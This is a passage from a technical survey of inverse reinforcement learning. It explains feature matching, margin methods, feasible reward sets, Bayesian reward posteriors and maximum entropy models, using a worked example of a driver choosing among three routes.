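The value v\* is the learner's lead over the demonstrator under the least favorable reward. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v\* would be the same if the opponent chose w first. The learner could then respond with the optimal policy for that w, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's, so v\* can't be negative.

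In the three-route example, the signs of the weights make both minutes and tolls bad. C is slower than A for the same toll, so the learner drops it. If the opponent's budget counts a minute and a toll as equal units, the best mixture is 58% A and 42% B. It averages 11.68 minutes and 0.58 tolls, which beats the driver by 0.12 on both counts. This mixture is better however the driver weighs time against tolls, provided that the driver dislikes both and cares about nothing else. If the driver took C to run an errand, switching to the mixture is a mistake. The opponent's weights, 0.2 per minute and 0.8 per toll, are the ones that limit the learner's lead to 0.12, not an estimate of the driver's preferences.

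The game has one column for every deterministic policy, which is far too many to list, so Syed and Schapire use multiplicative weights. All features start with equal weight. In each round the algorithm finds the optimal policy for the current weights, then shrinks each feature's weight according to how well the policy does on that feature relative to the demonstrator. Features on which the policy lags gain influence in later rounds. The algorithm returns an equal mixture of all the policies it found. The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k in the bound for the projection algorithm.

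In their own driving simulator, Syed and Schapire trained the projection algorithm and the game version on a fast driver who hit 1.1 cars per second. The projection algorithm reproduced that rate exactly, while the game version drove just as fast but hit 0.5 cars per second. A second, deliberately bad driver drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and kept leaving the road. The projection algorithm copied all of this behavior, but the game version drove at medium speed, hit no cars and stayed off the grass. The game version produced the same result with no demonstrations, so in that case its skill came entirely from the signs the designers had assigned to the features. A designer who is unsure of a sign can include both a feature and its negative, but if every feature comes with its negative, v\* falls to zero and the learner mimics the demonstrator again.

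Both algorithms produce mixtures of policies, which are awkward to use and inspect. Syed and colleagues (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, avoided mixtures by solving for the occupancy measure ρ. Feature expectations are sums over ρ, so the game becomes a single linear program whose constraints keep visits into and out of each state consistent. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s gives an ordinary policy. The method ran up to two orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones. Abbeel and Ng had suggested the idea in their closing discussion but doubted it would suit large problems.

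### Margins that grow with the mistake

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) addressed a different problem, how to set the costs a mobile robot uses to plan its path. The robot's perception system describes each cell of the ground ahead, for example as "grass, sloping, 20 cm of vegetation", and a planner finds the lowest-cost path across the cells. Engineers converted these descriptions into costs by hand, adjusting the numbers until the robot behaved as intended. Ratliff and colleagues wanted to learn the conversion from paths drawn on several maps, then use it on new maps with new goals.

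They treated this as structured prediction, a branch of supervised learning where the output is a whole object with interlocking parts. Here the input is a map and the output is an entire path. A loss L_i(y) measures how far a path y departs from the demonstrated path y_i on map i, for example by counting the cells it visits that the teacher's path did not. With f_i(y) as the summed features along y, the learner minimizes

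(λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σ_i { max_y [w·f_i(y) + L_i(y)] − w·f_i(y_i) }.

The term in braces is zero only if the demonstrated path scores better than every alternative by at least that alternative's loss. A path one cell to the left has to score only slightly worse, but a path through a building has to score much worse. The ½‖w‖² term stops the learner from meeting these margins by scaling up the weights. The margins rule out the all-zero reward as a trivial solution, because it makes every path tie and so incurs the full loss.

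The maximum over paths looks forbidding, but L is a sum over cells, so it amounts to ordinary planning with a bonus for leaving the demonstrated path. That gives a simple training step. On each map, run the planner with the bonus to get a path y\*_i, and update

w ← w − α [ λw + (1/n) Σ_i (f_i(y\*_i) − f_i(y_i)) ].

If the planner's path crosses more grass than the teacher's, the method lowers the reward for grass. It works with any fast planner, including A\*, the standard search algorithm in robotics, as long as all costs stay positive. The objective is convex but has corners, so the method uses subgradient descent instead of ordinary gradient descent. It converges to the optimum if the step size shrinks over time, and with a fixed step size it quickly reaches a region around the optimum.

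In one test, Ratliff and colleagues trained a planner on a single path across a satellite image. When the path kept to the road, the planner followed roads in a different part of the image, and when it kept to the trees, the planner stayed among trees. In another test, which used laser measurements taken from a helicopter, the learned paths kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass, often matching the teacher's route closely. They also trained a classifier to predict the next move directly, which is in effect behavioral cloning. It picked the right neighboring cell 70% to 85% of the time, but its paths still matched the teacher's poorly, as compounding errors would suggest. Labeling terrain by hand as low, medium or high cost gave cost maps that looked right but produced worse plans. The terrain tests were small and several of the comparisons were made by eye, but margin methods were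 later used in field robots.

Ratliff and colleagues choose weights that make a planner imitate the teacher well, without assuming that the teacher has a reward. This is an advantage when the goal is to imitate, but the method can perform poorly when demonstrations conflict.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that margin planning has difficulty when no single reward makes the demonstrated behavior both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They considered this common, because people are imperfect and planners have only part of the information people have. The ten trips support the objection, since margin planning gives the majority route its margin but almost ignores how often the driver chose each of the others. If each trip is a training example, with a loss of 1 for predicting any other route, and λ is small,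 the best weights are −1/6 per minute and +1/3 per toll. A then beats both other routes by exactly 1, but B and C tie, though the driver chose B three times as often as C. The positive toll weight would also imply that the driver likes paying tolls. Forbidding positive weights, as a planner like A\* requires, gives −1/4 per minute and 0 per toll, which is hardly better.

Ziebart and colleagues also compared the methods on 7,403 test trips by Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Routes predicted by margin planning shared 75.3% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72.4% for predicting the fastest route and 78.8% for the Ziebart group's own probabilistic method. The group criticized feature matching as well, because when behavior is suboptimal, many different mixtures of policies match the same feature averages, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them.

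### Keeping every reward that fits

For about a decade, most new methods fitted a probability model of the demonstrator. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) returned to the optimality constraints, using them to estimate the feasible reward set, meaning all the rewards that make the demonstrator's policy optimal, and left the choice among them for later. Ng and Russell had characterized this set in 2000, but immediately picked one member of it.

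For example, if a driver takes route A every day, choosing A over C is optimal only if the driver does not like extra travel time, and choosing A over B is optimal only if a toll is no worse for the driver than four extra minutes. Every pair of weights on time and tolls that meets both conditions is feasible, including pairs under which the driver is indifferent to tolls or likes them.

The general form of the set is compact. In the discounted notation used so far, a reward is feasible exactly when

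r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)V(s′) − A(s, a),

where V is any function of the state and A is zero for actions that the demonstrator takes and any non-negative number for the others. The part with V is potential shaping again, and A is a free penalty on every road not taken.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data it takes to estimate this set when neither the dynamics nor the policy is known. They measured error by the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any reward in either set lies from its nearest neighbor in the other. For S states, A actions, a task of H steps, accuracy ε and failure probability δ, every algorithm needs at least on the order of

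(H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S)

samples in the worst case. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. Once S is large, doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the data, and this is in the friendly setting where the learner can query the environment and the expert in any state it likes.

The same paper found a problem with some restrictions that older methods place on rewards, such as Ng and Russell's use of rewards that depend only on the state. Suppose a driver always turns left, which leads to the bridge 51% of the time, while turning right leads there 50% of the time. With a state-only reward, the bridge must be at least as good as the alternative. But if a finite sample puts the left turn at 49%, the conclusion flips, and the bridge must be no better than the alternative. An arbitrarily small error in the estimated dynamics can therefore move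 the feasible set by a fixed distance, so only a perfect estimate of the dynamics guarantees a good estimate of the set. If the reward can also depend on the action, a small adjustment to the reward for turning left absorbs the error. Methods that require a minimum margin between the best action and the rest have the same problem as those with state-only rewards.

*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) gives efficient algorithms for a fixed dataset and for a learner that can explore, both of which need close to the fewest samples possible. The algorithm for fixed data uses pessimism, a technique from offline reinforcement learning that assumes the worst where data are scarce. The learned rewards also transfer to another environment if it is similar enough to the original.

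These results cover problems small enough to list every state. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, noted that no existing algorithm for estimating the feasible set scaled to larger problems. In *Reward Compatibility* (2025), they proved that no algorithm can learn the set efficiently without further assumptions, even in linear MDPs, where a known list of features describes both the rewards and the dynamics.

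They replaced the yes-or-no question of membership with a number, the amount by which the demonstrator falls short of optimal under a given reward:

J\*(r) − J^E(r),

where J\* is the best achievable total and J^E the demonstrator's. For the ten trips, a reward of −1 per minute and −4 per toll gives a shortfall of 0.6 minutes per trip. Pricing the toll at 2 minutes gives 1.2, and pricing it at 10 gives 4.8. The one trip on C no longer wipes out every useful reward. It merely adds to the shortfall. In linear MDPs with d features, an algorithm can judge rewards this way from about (H⁵d/ε²)(d + log(1/δ)) samples of the dynamics, a figure in which the number of states has disappeared. For fixed datasets, the 2025 algorithm still works only on small problems.

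The measure is better suited to screening rewards than to picking one. A reward of zero has a shortfall of zero, as in the 2000 formulation. Halving any reward also halves its shortfall, so shortfalls can be compared only between rewards on the same scale.

Recent work shrinks the set by collecting more informative demonstrations. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, intersect the sets from several imperfect demonstrators, while Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, vary the environment. Earlier theory had shown that demonstrations under sufficiently different dynamics can identify a reward well enough for it to transfer, but the choice of dynamics matters because demonstrations are hard to collect. Villin and colleagues cycle through all the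 available dynamics until they have a reliable first estimate, then pick whichever should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. Their guarantee covers transfer to any dynamics, and its rate does not worsen as the number of available dynamics grows. In their experiments, this method considerably reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

The driver who always takes A shows why the choice matters. On a day when B takes 20 minutes, another trip on A adds no information, because the toll was already known to be equivalent to at most four minutes of travel for this driver. Taking A when B takes only 12 minutes lowers that limit to two minutes.

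## Posterior distributions over rewards, from 2007

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the unknown reward as a random quantity and the demonstrator's actions as evidence about it. Their method gives every candidate reward a probability instead of picking one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a reward R after seeing demonstrations D, called the posterior, is

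P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R).

The prior P(R) expresses how plausible each reward is before any demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir mostly gave each state an independent reward. They suggested a uniform prior if the analyst has no information, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior if most rewards are probably close to zero, and a Beta prior with peaks at both extremes if a few states are goals. Later methods also learn priors from related tasks.

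The likelihood P(D | R) is the probability that a demonstrator with reward R would act as observed:

P(D | R) = Π exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, a′)),

with the product over demonstrated state-action pairs and the sum over the actions available in each state. This is softmax choice with β = 1/σ, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. The Q-values come from the ordinary Bellman equation, not the soft one, so the model demonstrator makes mistakes now but values each action as if no more mistakes will follow. Rust had taken care to avoid this kind of inconsistency. It makes no difference for a single choice, like the driver's.

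Suppose the analyst already knows that each minute costs the driver 0.3, and thinks a toll is equally likely to cost 0.5 or 1.5. With β = 1, the two possibilities predict different shares of trips:

| Cost of a toll | Route A | Route B | Route C | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 50% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 54% | 7% | 50% | 24% |

The likelihood of six trips on A, three on B and one on C, found by multiplying the predicted shares, is about 3.1 times as high when avoiding a toll is worth 1.7 minutes to this driver as when it is worth five. The five-minute value still has a 24% probability.

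### Walking through the rewards

Nobody can list all the candidates when every state has its own reward. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw samples from the posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each candidate in proportion to its probability. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, works on a grid of possible reward vectors:

1. Start from a random reward R on the grid and find its optimal policy.
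2. Pick a neighboring reward R̃ at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under R̃. If some action now beats the policy's choice, update the policy with a few steps of policy iteration, a standard planning method.
4. Move to R̃ with probability min{1, P(R̃ | D)/P(R | D)}, and otherwise stay at R.
5. Repeat from step 2, and average the rewards visited.

Step 4 uses only the ratio of two posteriors, so the unknown constant in Bayes' theorem cancels. With the driver's two toll costs, the walk always accepts a move from 1.5 to 0.5 but accepts the reverse move only 32% of the time, so in the long run it spends 3.1 times as long at 0.5 as at 1.5.

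Ramachandran and Amir proved that, for a uniform prior and N states, the number of steps needed grows only as N² if the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. This rescaling doesn't affect the optimal policy, but with β fixed it makes the expert look almost random. N observations can then shift the odds between two rewards by no more than a fixed factor, however large N is, so the proof has little bearing on cases where the demonstrations are informative.

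Ramachandran and Amir tested their PolicyWalk algorithm on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. One was a reinforcement learning program stopped shortly before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk's reward estimates were considerably closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. In simulated adventure games, a prior under which similar situations have similar rewards did better than priors that treated every state separately.

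### Which reward to optimize

A program that has to act needs one policy, not a distribution. If the aim is the highest expected value, the right choice is the optimal policy for the posterior-mean reward. A policy's value is linear in the reward, with the occupancy measure ρ^π as the weights, so averaging over the posterior gives

E[V^π] = Σ ρ^π(s, a) E[R(s, a)],

which is the value of π under the mean reward.

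The driver's mean toll cost is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1.5 = 0.74. Suppose roadworks add two minutes to A. With the most probable toll cost, 0.5, A looks better because it costs 4.1 and B costs 4.2. With the mean toll cost, A costs 4.34, so B is better. Choosing A over B would gain 0.1 if the toll cost is 0.5 and lose 0.9 if it is 1.5, which makes A worse on average.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the posterior mean averages over many rewards that contradict the demonstrations. They tested a five-state chain with an expert who acted optimally in every state and a prior centered on the true reward. The optimal policy for the posterior mean still chose a wrong action in one state, while the most probable reward gave the right policy in all five. On grids with 36 to 256 reward weights, the most probable reward lost less value than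 the sampled mean in all four comparisons that used the true prior, with a loss of 0.16 against 2.21 for the mean in the first.

The example doesn't contradict the proof, which shows that the mean is the best choice on average if the prior and likelihood are correct. Choi and Kim's expert never made mistakes, but the softmax likelihood allowed for them, so it left some probability on rewards that the expert's behavior had ruled out.

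### Margin methods as most-probable rewards

The most probable reward maximizes log P(D | R) + log P(R), a measure of fit plus a penalty. The logarithm of a Laplacian prior is a constant minus a multiple of Σ|R(s)|, the same L1 penalty that Ng and Russell used. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under this prior when the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known.

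Choi and Kim extended the idea by replacing the softmax likelihood with exp(βf), where f can be any score of how well a reward fits. Maximum margin planning, without its loss for straying from the demonstrated path, then corresponds to a Gaussian prior and an f based on how far the demonstrator's value falls short of the best achievable. The logarithm of the prior gives the squared penalty on the weights. Syed and Schapire's game corresponds to a uniform prior, with f as the learner's lead over the demonstrator on the learner's worst feature.

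These scores were designed to peak in a useful place, and they are doubtful models of human error. In the driver's case, both toll costs give a shortfall of exactly 0.39 per trip, so the margin likelihood can't distinguish between them, even though the two costs predict clearly different shares for each route.

### Avoiding a solved problem for every sample

PolicyWalk needs optimal Q-values for each reward it considers. On small problems the previous policy is a good starting point, but with neural networks a single solution can take hours, and Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a sampler would need thousands. Their alternative, AVRIL, uses variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimization. The analyst chooses a simple family of distributions, here a normal distribution for each reward, and adjusts its means and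 variances to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. AVRIL trains one network for this distribution q and another for the Q-values, maximizing

Σ log softmax(βQ(s, a)) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ Σ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)).

The first term favors predicting the demonstrated actions, and the second keeps q close to the prior. The third keeps the networks consistent with each other, because Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) is the reward that the Q-values imply for a recorded step. The method has no inner loop and works offline.

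Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to intensive-care records of decisions about ventilators and antibiotics. It predicted clinicians' held-out decisions slightly more accurately than five other methods, and the inferred reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average. Neither result tests whether AVRIL's uncertainty about the reward is accurate. AVRIL learns only one set of Q-values, although each of the many rewards in a real posterior has its own set.

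Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went back to sampling but reversed the calculation. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and reads off the reward:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

If a shortcut has a Q-value of −6.5 and leads to a junction worth −5, its reward with γ = 0.9 must be −6.5 + 4.5 = −2. This calculation takes one step, without planning. The prior still applies to the rewards, with a correction factor for the change of variables. Once the maximum is smoothed, the calculation also has a gradient, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient to propose large moves that are likely to be accepted.

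PolicyWalk took 0.86 seconds per effectively independent sample on a grid with 9 states, and ValueWalk took 0.20. With 144 states, they took 246 and 0.77 seconds. In one example, the demonstrator headed for a terminal state with a reward of 10, but ValueWalk's posterior included mildly negative rewards for that state, because someone fleeing worse states would take the same path. A single estimate would hide this ambiguity. ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. It took 2 to 19 hours on three simulated control tasks, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

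*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combined the two ideas. Its method, QVIRL, fits a joint Gaussian distribution to the Q-values, including their correlations, and derives the reward distribution from it. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates it by combining actions two at a time. The group compared all three methods on 100 random grids of 64 states, with five short demonstrations each. In the last column, a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 100.

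| Method | True rewards inside the 90% intervals | Score of the policy for the mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 |

AVRIL's intervals were far too narrow, even though the group had tuned its λ to match ValueWalk's posterior as closely as possible. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, which no Bayesian IRL method had done before. It scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for a strong method that gives no posterior. No reference posterior exists for games of this size, so the evidence that QVIRL's reward intervals are accurate comes from the small grids.

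### Bounding what a policy might lose

Before a robot lifts a patient out of bed, the hospital would want to know how much worse the robot's policy might be than the best one. Feature matching bounds this loss. If the demonstrator is optimal and the absolute values of the reward weights sum to 1, a policy can lose at most the largest gap between its feature expectations and the demonstrator's. For a program that always takes A, that gap is 1.8, because the driver averages 11.8 minutes and A takes 10. The loss reaches 1.8 if the reward is +1 per minute, so the bound covers even a driver who prefers longer trips.

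Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider only rewards that are plausible given the demonstrations. Their method can assess any policy π, whatever its origin:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior, scaled so that the absolute weights sum to 1. Without a fixed scale, the loss could be any size.
2. For each sampled reward, compute the policy loss V\*_R − V^π_R, the gap between the best achievable value and the policy's.
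3. Sort the losses.
4. Read off a high quantile, such as the 95th percentile, moving up a few places to allow for the limited number of samples. With 500 samples and 95% confidence, this means the 483rd smallest loss instead of the 475th.

In finance, such a quantile is called the value at risk. With two extra minutes on A, the driver's program loses 0.9 with probability 24% if it takes A, and 0.1 with probability 76% if it takes B. The 95th percentile of the loss is therefore 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

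Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random grids with eight types of terrain, using policies from Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. They compared it with an older bound from Syed and Schapire's theory.

| Demonstrations | Average 95th-percentile bound | Average older bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. No policy in these grids can lose more than 10, so the older bound's first three values are useless. The new bound held in 98% of trials, but the comparison somewhat favors it. It depends on a prior and a model of the demonstrator's mistakes, neither of which the older bound needs, and the experiment drew the true rewards from the same uniform distribution as the prior.

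In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum gave the method one demonstration of safe driving with random lane changes. They then ranked three policies: one that drove safely but preferred the right lane, one that ignored other cars, and one that tried to hit them. The worst-case bound ranked the safe policy last because its lane use differed most from the demonstration. The 95th-percentile bound ranked all three correctly.

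### When the likelihood is wrong

The probabilistic bound fails if the analyst overestimates how reliable the demonstrator is. Brown and Niekum made demonstrators act at random 20% of the time and varied β, the demonstrator's assumed reliability. Values up to 10 gave reliable bounds that were tighter than the worst-case bound. At β = 50, the sampler treated mistakes as deliberate choices, and the bound often fell below the true loss. The analyst has to set β by hand and cannot separate it from the scale of the reward using the demonstrator's choices alone.

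For the ten trips, doubling β raises the odds for the cheaper toll from 3.1:1 to 7.8:1, so the chance of the expensive one drops to 11%. The 85th percentile of the loss from taking A then falls from 0.9 to zero, even though there is no new evidence about the driver.

Brown and Niekum found that frequently repeated state-action pairs could also distort the posterior, so they removed duplicates. In the driver example, removing duplicates would leave one trip on each route and odds of only 1.3 to 1, because most of the information is in how often the driver took each route.

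More data do not correct a likelihood that omits something important. If the driver takes B to drop a child at school, but the features cover only minutes and tolls, each further trip on B will raise the posterior probability that the driver dislikes tolls. Using a high quantile of the posterior does not protect against this error if every reward in the posterior leaves out the school.

### Choosing the next demonstration

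A posterior can also help identify the most useful demonstration to request. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) reused the value-at-risk bound to request demonstrations where the current policy has the highest plausible loss. Another rule, from 2023, starts demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) showed that this rule can get stuck. Its test grid had a "jail" state where all actions were equally useless, so the expert chose among them at random. The rule requested demonstrations from the jail forever, and these gave no information about the reward.

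Bajgar and colleagues looked for a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) policy, meaning one whose loss exceeds ε with posterior probability at most δ. Their rule for requesting demonstrations compares the learned policy's action in each state with every alternative and classes that action as correct, nearly correct or wrong, where wrong means a loss of at least (1 − γ)ε. It then selects the demonstration that should give the most information about these classes.

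They also proved that this process ends. If no policy yet meets the standard, some state has a probability of at least δ/|S| that the learned action is wrong. Watching the expert there yields a guaranteed minimum of information on average, because a softmax expert favors better actions. The initial uncertainty is finite, so dividing it by that minimum bounds the expected number of queries:

4 log(3) |A|³(|A| − 1)⁴|S|² / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²).

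This was the first such guarantee for active IRL with imperfect experts, but the number of queries is about 1.5 trillion for 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1. In an experiment with 100 states and β = 4, a variant that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the 0.1 standard within 50 queries. On a smaller grid where all states were equally likely starting points, the value-at-risk rule did about as well as the new ones.

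The theorem assumes finitely many states, known dynamics, and a softmax expert with known β, so its guarantee does not extend to Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing simulator with continuous states. QVIRL has since made active queries practical there, and both the value-at-risk rule and a rule that seeks information about the reward clearly beat random queries.

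## Maximum entropy methods, from 2008

Ziebart and colleagues chose among the distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's averages by using the principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes had proposed in statistical physics in 1957. The principle selects the matching distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p. Any other choice would favor some paths for reasons that the averages don't support.

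Suppose someone recorded only the driver's average travel time, 11.8 minutes. Taking A 55% of the time and B 45% gives that average, but so does taking A 70% of the time and C 30%. Each mixture leaves out an option, C or B, that the recorded average doesn't rule out. Of all the mixtures with that average, the one with the most entropy is 62.2% A, 23.4% B and 14.4% C.

### From averages to reward weights

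Let f(ζ) be the summed features of a path ζ, and f̃ their average over the demonstrations. The task is to maximize the entropy of p subject to Σ p(ζ)f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ p(ζ) = 1. With multipliers θ for the features and λ for the total, setting the derivative with respect to p(ζ) to zero gives

−log p(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0,

and therefore

p(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ)).

The multipliers serve as reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

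The weights still have to be found. Under this distribution, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), plus nothing else that depends on θ. The derivative of log Z is the model's own expected feature total, so the gradient is

f̃ − Σ p(ζ)f(ζ),

the observed features minus the expected ones. It reaches zero exactly when the two match, so the most likely weights are also the maximum entropy weights. The problem is convex, which means that following the gradient cannot end in a merely local optimum.

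For the ten trips, both weights start at zero, so each route has probability 1/3. The model's expected values are then 13.3 minutes and 0.67 tolls per trip, while the driver averaged 11.8 and 0.7. The gradient is −1.53 for minutes and +0.03 for tolls, so the first step makes tolls very slightly attractive. As the weight on minutes falls, A's share grows, the model's expected tolls rise above the driver's average, and the toll weight turns negative.

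The gradient reaches zero at −(log 6)/6, or about −0.299, per minute and log 2 − (2/3) log 6, or about −0.501, per toll. These weights reproduce the observed route shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and they match the estimates from Rust's model of private shocks, with a toll worth about 1.7 minutes. Only one mixture of the three routes matches the two averages, so maximizing entropy does not affect the choice of mixture here. Abbeel and Ng's method finds the same mixture, but the maximum entropy method also gives a pair of weights that can be used to predict what happens when a route changes.

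On a road network, the number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can list them. The algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues works with states instead:

1. Backward pass. Set Z = 1 at the destination and work back from it, computing Z(s, a) = exp(r(s)) Σ P(s′ | s, a)Z(s′) and Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a). The policy is π(a | s) = Z(s, a)/Z(s).
2. Forward pass. Start from the initial state and apply this policy step by step, adding up the expected number of visits D(s) to each state.
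3. Update. Change the weights by a small multiple of f̃ − Σ D(s)f(s), and repeat.

When outcomes are certain, Z(s) is the total weight of all the paths from s to the destination. That total can be infinite even if every road has a cost, because there may be so many paths that go around in circles. If a junction has two loops that each cost 0.5, the total weight of the paths with n + 1 laps is 2e^(−0.5), or about 1.21, times that of the paths with n laps, so the sum diverges.

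### When outcomes are random

For random dynamics, the 2008 paper assumed that chance has only a limited effect on behavior, and multiplied each path's weight by the probabilities of its transitions:

p(ζ) ∝ exp(θ·f(ζ)) Π P(s′ | s, a).

In the earlier example, a driver chooses between a side street worth −6 and a ring road worth 0 when clear and −10 when jammed. If the ring road is jammed 90% of the time, it is worth −9 on average, so a sensible driver avoids it. The 2008 model gives the ring road a weight of 0.1 × e⁰ + 0.9 × e^(−10), about 0.1, and the side street a weight of e^(−6), about 0.0025, so it predicts that the driver takes the ring road 98% of the time.

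*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains the mistake. Moving the transition probability inside the exponential turns it into a penalty of −log P, as if the demonstrator could get the outcome they wanted by accepting that penalty. A clear ring road, which has a 10% chance, carries a penalty of log 10, or about 2.3, which is less than the side street's 6. But no real policy can make a 10% event happen more than 10% of the time.

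The error also limits what the model can learn. Suppose the numbers in the example are minutes of delay, and an analyst fits a single weight per minute to a driver who takes the side street every day. The 2008 model never gives the side street a probability above 58%, whatever the weight.

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) replaced the heuristic argument behind the formula with a proper derivation. It showed that, among the distributions that match the features, the 2008 distribution is the closest to the dynamics in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This explains where the model comes from but doesn't fix its flaw, since the distributions it chooses among include ones that change the odds of a jam. Snoswell, Singh and Ye also found that the published algorithm computes the gradient only approximately when outcomes are random, which Ziebart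 confirmed to them, and that most online implementations had copied that algorithm. Their exact algorithm recovered rewards better.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired the model by changing what it maximizes. The entropy of a whole path includes the randomness of the traffic as well as the driver's, so maximizing it favors actions with unpredictable results. Causal entropy counts only the unpredictability of each action, given what the demonstrator has seen by then:

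H = Σ E[−log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

The dynamics stay fixed, and the method maximizes H over policies that match the observed features. The solution is again a backward recursion:

log Z(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) log Z(s′),

with Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a) and π(a | s) = Z(s, a)/Z(s) as before. The 2008 version averages Z over the possible next states, and this one averages log Z. For the ring road, that changes log(0.1 × e⁰ + 0.9 × e^(−10)) = −2.3 into 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9, and the predicted share falls from 98% to 5%.

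If we write Q for log Z(s, a) and V for log Z(s), the recursion becomes the soft Bellman equation and the policy becomes softmax choice. Econometricians had derived both from private shocks in the 1980s. When outcomes are certain, each action leads to only one next state, so the average has a single term and the 2008 and 2010 models agree.

The gradient is still the observed features minus the expected features. Gleave and Toyer show that it also follows from likelihood alone. Their derivation extends to rewards that are not weighted sums of features, such as neural networks, where the feature-matching argument does not apply.

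Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2010 model in a pursuit game, where three agents on a four-by-four grid chased or avoided one another and their moves often failed. Each agent followed an optimal policy for a randomly drawn planning horizon rather than making softmax choices, so the data did not come from the model being tested. The causal entropy model still predicted the agents' moves consistently better than the older approach across six versions of the game.

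In a second test, the task was to make a simulated helicopter hover, given five demonstration flights by a controller with random noise in its actions. Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function made those flights optimal. The optimal controller for the costs learned by the maximum causal entropy method hovered better than the demonstrations. But random noise is the easiest kind of error for this method to handle, because it has no consistent pattern that could be mistaken for a preference.

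### Label bias and overlapping routes

Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood applies softmax choice to optimal Q-values, not soft ones. The 2008 paper showed that this can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from home to work. One leaves on its own road, while the other two share a road at first and then split. At the first junction both roads have the same optimal value, so each gets 50%, and the two routes that share a road get 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model can also give the same three routes different probabilities on the way home than on the way to work, because the junctions come in a different order.

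This is called label bias, a term from language processing. It can make the worst route the most likely. If the separate route is worth −5.1 and the other two are worth −5 each, the action-by-action model gives the separate route a probability of 47% and the others 26% each.

The soft Bellman equation also assigns probabilities one action at a time, but it avoids the bias. It gives the shared road a value log 2 higher than that of either of its routes alone, so two thirds of the trips use that road.

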